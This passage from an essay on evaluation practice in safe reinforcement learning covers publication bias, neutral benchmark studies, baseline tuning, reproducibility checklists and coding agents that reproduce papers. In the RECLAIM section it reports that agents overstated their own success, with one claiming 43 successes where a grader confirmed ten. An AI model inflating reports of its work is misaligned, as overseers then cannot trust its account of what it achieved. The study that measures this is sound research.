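where σ is the standard error, t is the threshold divided by σ, and φ and Φ describe the standard bell curve, as before. With σ = 3 and t = 1, about 16% of teams publish, and they report 4.6 fewer violations on average. Readers would see a 23% improvement from a method with no advantage at all. If the experiments were large enough to bring the standard error down to 1, only about one team in 740 would reach the same threshold.

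Small experiments are common in RL. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing averages of five runs per game on one set of Atari games gives a false positive more than half the time.

In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) used this link between study size and bias to correct published results. They examined programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Studies with more patients reported lower accuracy, although more data should make the programs more accurate. The researchers built a model on the assumption that small studies vary more, overfit more, and are published only if their accuracy exceeds some threshold. They fitted it to the published results to estimate the accuracy that a very large study would find.

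They compared three of these corrected estimates with later, larger studies, and two were roughly right. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimated 88% (interval 84–96%), and a study that used 85,721 brain scans found 91%. For schizophrenia, they estimated 73% (70–81%), and the later study found 80%. Their estimate for autism, 87% (80–93%), was still too optimistic, as a study of 1,026 people found 75%.

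One way to look for selective publication in safe RL is to plot each paper's reported reduction in violations against its number of seeds. If papers with more seeds report smaller reductions, selective publication is one possible cause. Another is that careful groups may use both more seeds and better baselines, and the plot alone could not distinguish between the two.

### Comparisons by people with nothing to promote

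Boulesteix and Eugster propose neutral comparison studies as a remedy. The main purpose of these studies is to compare methods. Their authors favour none of the methods and choose the methods, data and measures by stated criteria. Boulesteix and Eugster liken such studies to the large clinical trials that follow a drug's first small tests. Medical journals would never publish only small early trials, but computational journals often publish only the equivalent.

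Their best argument is that researchers tend to accept the result when a rival method performs slightly worse than expected, but look for a programming error when their own method does. Even honest researchers can have this bias. It largely doesn't affect comparisons between two older methods in a paper that introduces a third, but those comparisons may still be poor because the researchers have given neither method much attention.

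Neutral authors still have many choices to make. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They varied which data sets were included (nine options), how accuracy was measured (two), how failed runs were handled (four) and how results were combined (four), giving 288 defensible analyses. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and ten came last or tied for last in at least one. They also changed these choices step by step to improve each method's rank, and most methods reached the best rank found this way in at most two changes.

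The ranking was not arbitrary, however, since one method came first or second in about half of the analyses. The choice of data sets and the measure of accuracy mattered most. In safe RL, the equivalent choices are the tasks and the definition of safety, and authors also have to set a cost limit. McGreivy and Hakim suggest registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the experiments and promises to publish the results whatever they are. Authors would then have less room to choose a flattering analysis, and fewer negative results would go unpublished.

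Safe RL already has a few studies that come close to the definition of a neutral comparison. In one, Tomilin and colleagues had a simulator to promote, but no algorithm. Their simulator also makes neutral comparisons faster to run. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium. This let them train every method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks to see how many seeds a comparison needs. The 95% interval extended about 40% on either side of the average score with three seeds, and 22% with five. Many reported differences between methods are smaller than that.

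### Whether the audit applies to safe RL

Nobody appears to have done a comparable audit of safe RL, which would mean collecting the papers that claim fewer violations, checking each baseline against fixed rules and publishing the share that failed.

The closest studies are about other fields. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) tallies the baselines used in RL work in particle physics, including accelerator control. Thirteen works with experimental results reported no comparison, and 11 compared RL only with human operators, random sampling or other RL agents. Comparisons with strong traditional methods were more common in accelerator control than in some other areas. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external attempt to break its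 central claim. With only ten papers sampled, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

Similar problems are likely in safe RL, because researchers have the same incentive to show that their method wins and usually code or configure the baseline themselves. Weak evaluation is also common outside physics. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a review of 769 machine translation papers, which found that researchers increasingly relied on differences in an automatic score without testing them for statistical significance.

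The equal-accuracy rule has a close counterpart in safe RL, where rewards are comparable only at similar costs, as with CPO on Safety Gym. A safe RL algorithm can give up reward for safety, just as a solver can give up accuracy for speed. Suppose a new method has 30% fewer violations than a Lagrangian baseline but earns 20% less reward. Tightening the baseline's cost limit might produce the same result. Safe RL researchers also have more freedom than those who work on equations, since they can choose the cost limit as well as the task, and Spoor and colleagues found that either choice can change which algorithm performs best.

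But the 79% figure is a poor estimate for safe RL because the fields differ. McGreivy and Hakim partly blame a lack of expertise, because machine learning researchers had to choose a baseline from numerical analysis, which they did not know well. Most safe RL researchers compare their method with other RL algorithms, which they understand better. The two fields are more alike when safe RL researchers compare a learned policy with a classical controller, as in the studies where Reiter and colleagues found no robust control.

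Safe RL also has shared benchmarks and code libraries. If a paper uses the usual settings and reports twice the usual cost for PPO-Lagrangian on a standard task, an informed reader can notice that something went wrong. Readers can't make this check when a paper uses its own simulator.

The baseline's safety results may also be more robust than its reward results. Tomilin and colleagues varied each algorithm's settings and found that the cost of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit in most cases, while their reward depended heavily on general settings such as PPO's clip value. This suggests that retuning is more likely to erase a published advantage in reward than to overturn a finding that these baselines meet their limit, so papers that report them far exceeding it deserve a closer look.

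People tend to recheck claims they already doubt. Suppose 30% of the claims in a field are badly inflated, and researchers are three times as likely to recheck an inflated claim as a sound one. Then 56% of the rechecked claims would be inflated, almost twice the share in the field. The bias is worse among published re-evaluations, because one that only confirms the original is hard to publish. This may affect the cases from recommender systems and metric learning, and the re-evaluations of CPO and quadrotor control. The audit of equation solvers largely avoids the problem because it covers every article its authors could find.

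So the direction of the bias probably carries over to safe RL, but its size is unknown. A modest audit could estimate it. A random sample of 50 papers would give the share with weak baselines to within about 14 percentage points, and auditors could check many comparisons by reading the papers, without training anything.

### Rerunning code and testing claims

A published result can be checked in two ways, which proposals for making research more reliable often treat as one. The simpler way is to rerun the original code and see whether it produces the published numbers. The more demanding way is to test the claim again with new seeds, other tasks, an independent implementation or a stronger baseline.

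A comparison with a badly tuned baseline can still be reproduced exactly. McGreivy and Hakim reproduced the main results of six articles, then achieved much better performance with a different baseline. The reported numbers were correct but didn't support the articles' conclusions.

Even a rerun can be hard to interpret in RL. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated their five racetrack runs with the same seeds, the reward differed by up to 47% within a pair, and in four of the five pairs the cost differed by more than a factor of two at some point during training. Anyone who reruns an experiment like this has to accept a wide range of results, which makes it easier for a wrong result to pass.

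### Checklists and released code

Several conferences now ask authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist covering things like code, data and hyperparameters. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess the documentation of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%.

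Checklists don't seem to have caused this improvement in documentation. For seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences, Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly improvement before and after the conference introduced its checklist. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. The clearest exception was information about hardware, which authors reported much more often afterwards, especially at NeurIPS. The trend towards openness had started earlier, and some items had little room left to improve. This is decent evidence that checklists did not make documentation improve faster in general, but it doesn't show whether they led authors to run better experiments.

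The evidence for releasing code is stronger but comes from few papers. A replication study by Gundersen and colleagues reached the original conclusions for six of seven papers that shared code and data, but for only five of 15 that shared data alone. The 95% intervals, about 49–97% and 15–58%, overlap. Coakley and colleagues combined these two rates with their own counts to estimate that 64% of papers from 2024 are reproducible, compared with 28% in 2014. They call the estimate highly uncertain. It also covers only whether others can reach the same conclusion from the same data, not whether the conclusion holds on new data.

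Good descriptions can partly make up for missing code. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff reports that he tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162 (64%).

Code also stops working over time. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) notes that RL researchers often stop maintaining their code after publication, which leaves users with outdated dependencies and unresolved bugs. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, two computer scientists could run the code of only 48% of the 601 papers they examined. Released code is still valuable for safe RL because it lets a sceptical reader see how the baseline was tuned and try other settings, but few researchers get credit for doing that work.

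### AI agents that reproduce papers

AI agents could do much of this checking. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed one central result, the accepted margin of error and a computing budget in advance. A separate language model graded each attempt from its logs and output files rather than the agent's own report.

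Success depended heavily on what the authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. When the agents had to train the models themselves, the best rate was 27%, and when they also had to write the code, it was 15%. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The table sorts the attempts by their main outcome. (It has 72 successes because the program that assigned the labels put one under another heading.)

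| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the margin | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
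| Repeated a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The 76 faithful experiments that gave a different result are the hardest to interpret. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the random seed or hardware may have changed the result, or the paper may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they could not tell which explanation was right, and an agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

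The agents' own reports of success were also unreliable. Agents claimed success 128 times. One claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only ten of its attempts.

These rates probably understate what the best current agents can do, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The attempts were cheap, at about $12 each or $66 per success. But for the papers with the largest computing budgets, only one of 48 attempts succeeded, and the agents used 6% of the available computing time. This matters for safe RL, where a convincing comparison needs many long training runs.

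*RESCORE* (Bhat, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a similar project in control engineering. It started with 500 highly cited papers from a leading control conference and kept 221 after excluding those with missing parameters, hardware experiments or neural networks that needed training, so its results don't cover most of safe RL. Its agents rebuilt simulations for 194 of the 221, and human experts rated 32% of the results as close to the published plots or better. Papers on safety and barrier functions had the highest average score.

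One of their examples shows how easily a reimplementation can go wrong. An agent rebuilding a safety filter for a car that follows another car confused two formulas with almost identical slopes but different safe stopping distances, 5 metres and 1 metre. The program ran without errors, but the filter intervened too aggressively. The agent corrected the mistake after comparing its plot with the one in the paper. A researcher who made the same mistake when coding a baseline for a new task would have no published plot to check the result against.

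The largest effort so far was in summer 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. According to a summary of the report by Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations were wrong. Participants chose papers that interested them, so the 23% is not an estimate for the whole conference.

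Some of the confirmed problems would be serious in a safety paper. In one case, the loss function in the code did not match the one in the theory. In another, a method's failures appeared only after the published experiments had ended.

Most successful attempts in *RECLAIM* ran the original paper's main program, so they were closer to reruns than to fresh tests. Agents can also run fresh tests, which are harder. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had an agent improve the training of simulated spacecraft controllers. The researchers accepted an improvement only if it clearly exceeded the normal variation between seeds and held up on new seeds. On a docking task with a forbidden zone, the agent found a policy that stayed out of the zone with every seed, while a random search over the same settings found no acceptable policy.

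Jain and Linares used the agent to develop new controllers, but an independent group could use a similar agent to tune the baseline in a published safe RL paper. The group would have to give the agent the same cost limit and at least as many trials as the published method received, then compare the two methods on new seeds. McGreivy and Hakim needed years of expertise in numerical methods to find stronger baselines for ten articles. Tuning a Lagrangian multiplier takes far less expertise, so safe RL may be easier to audit than the field they examined.
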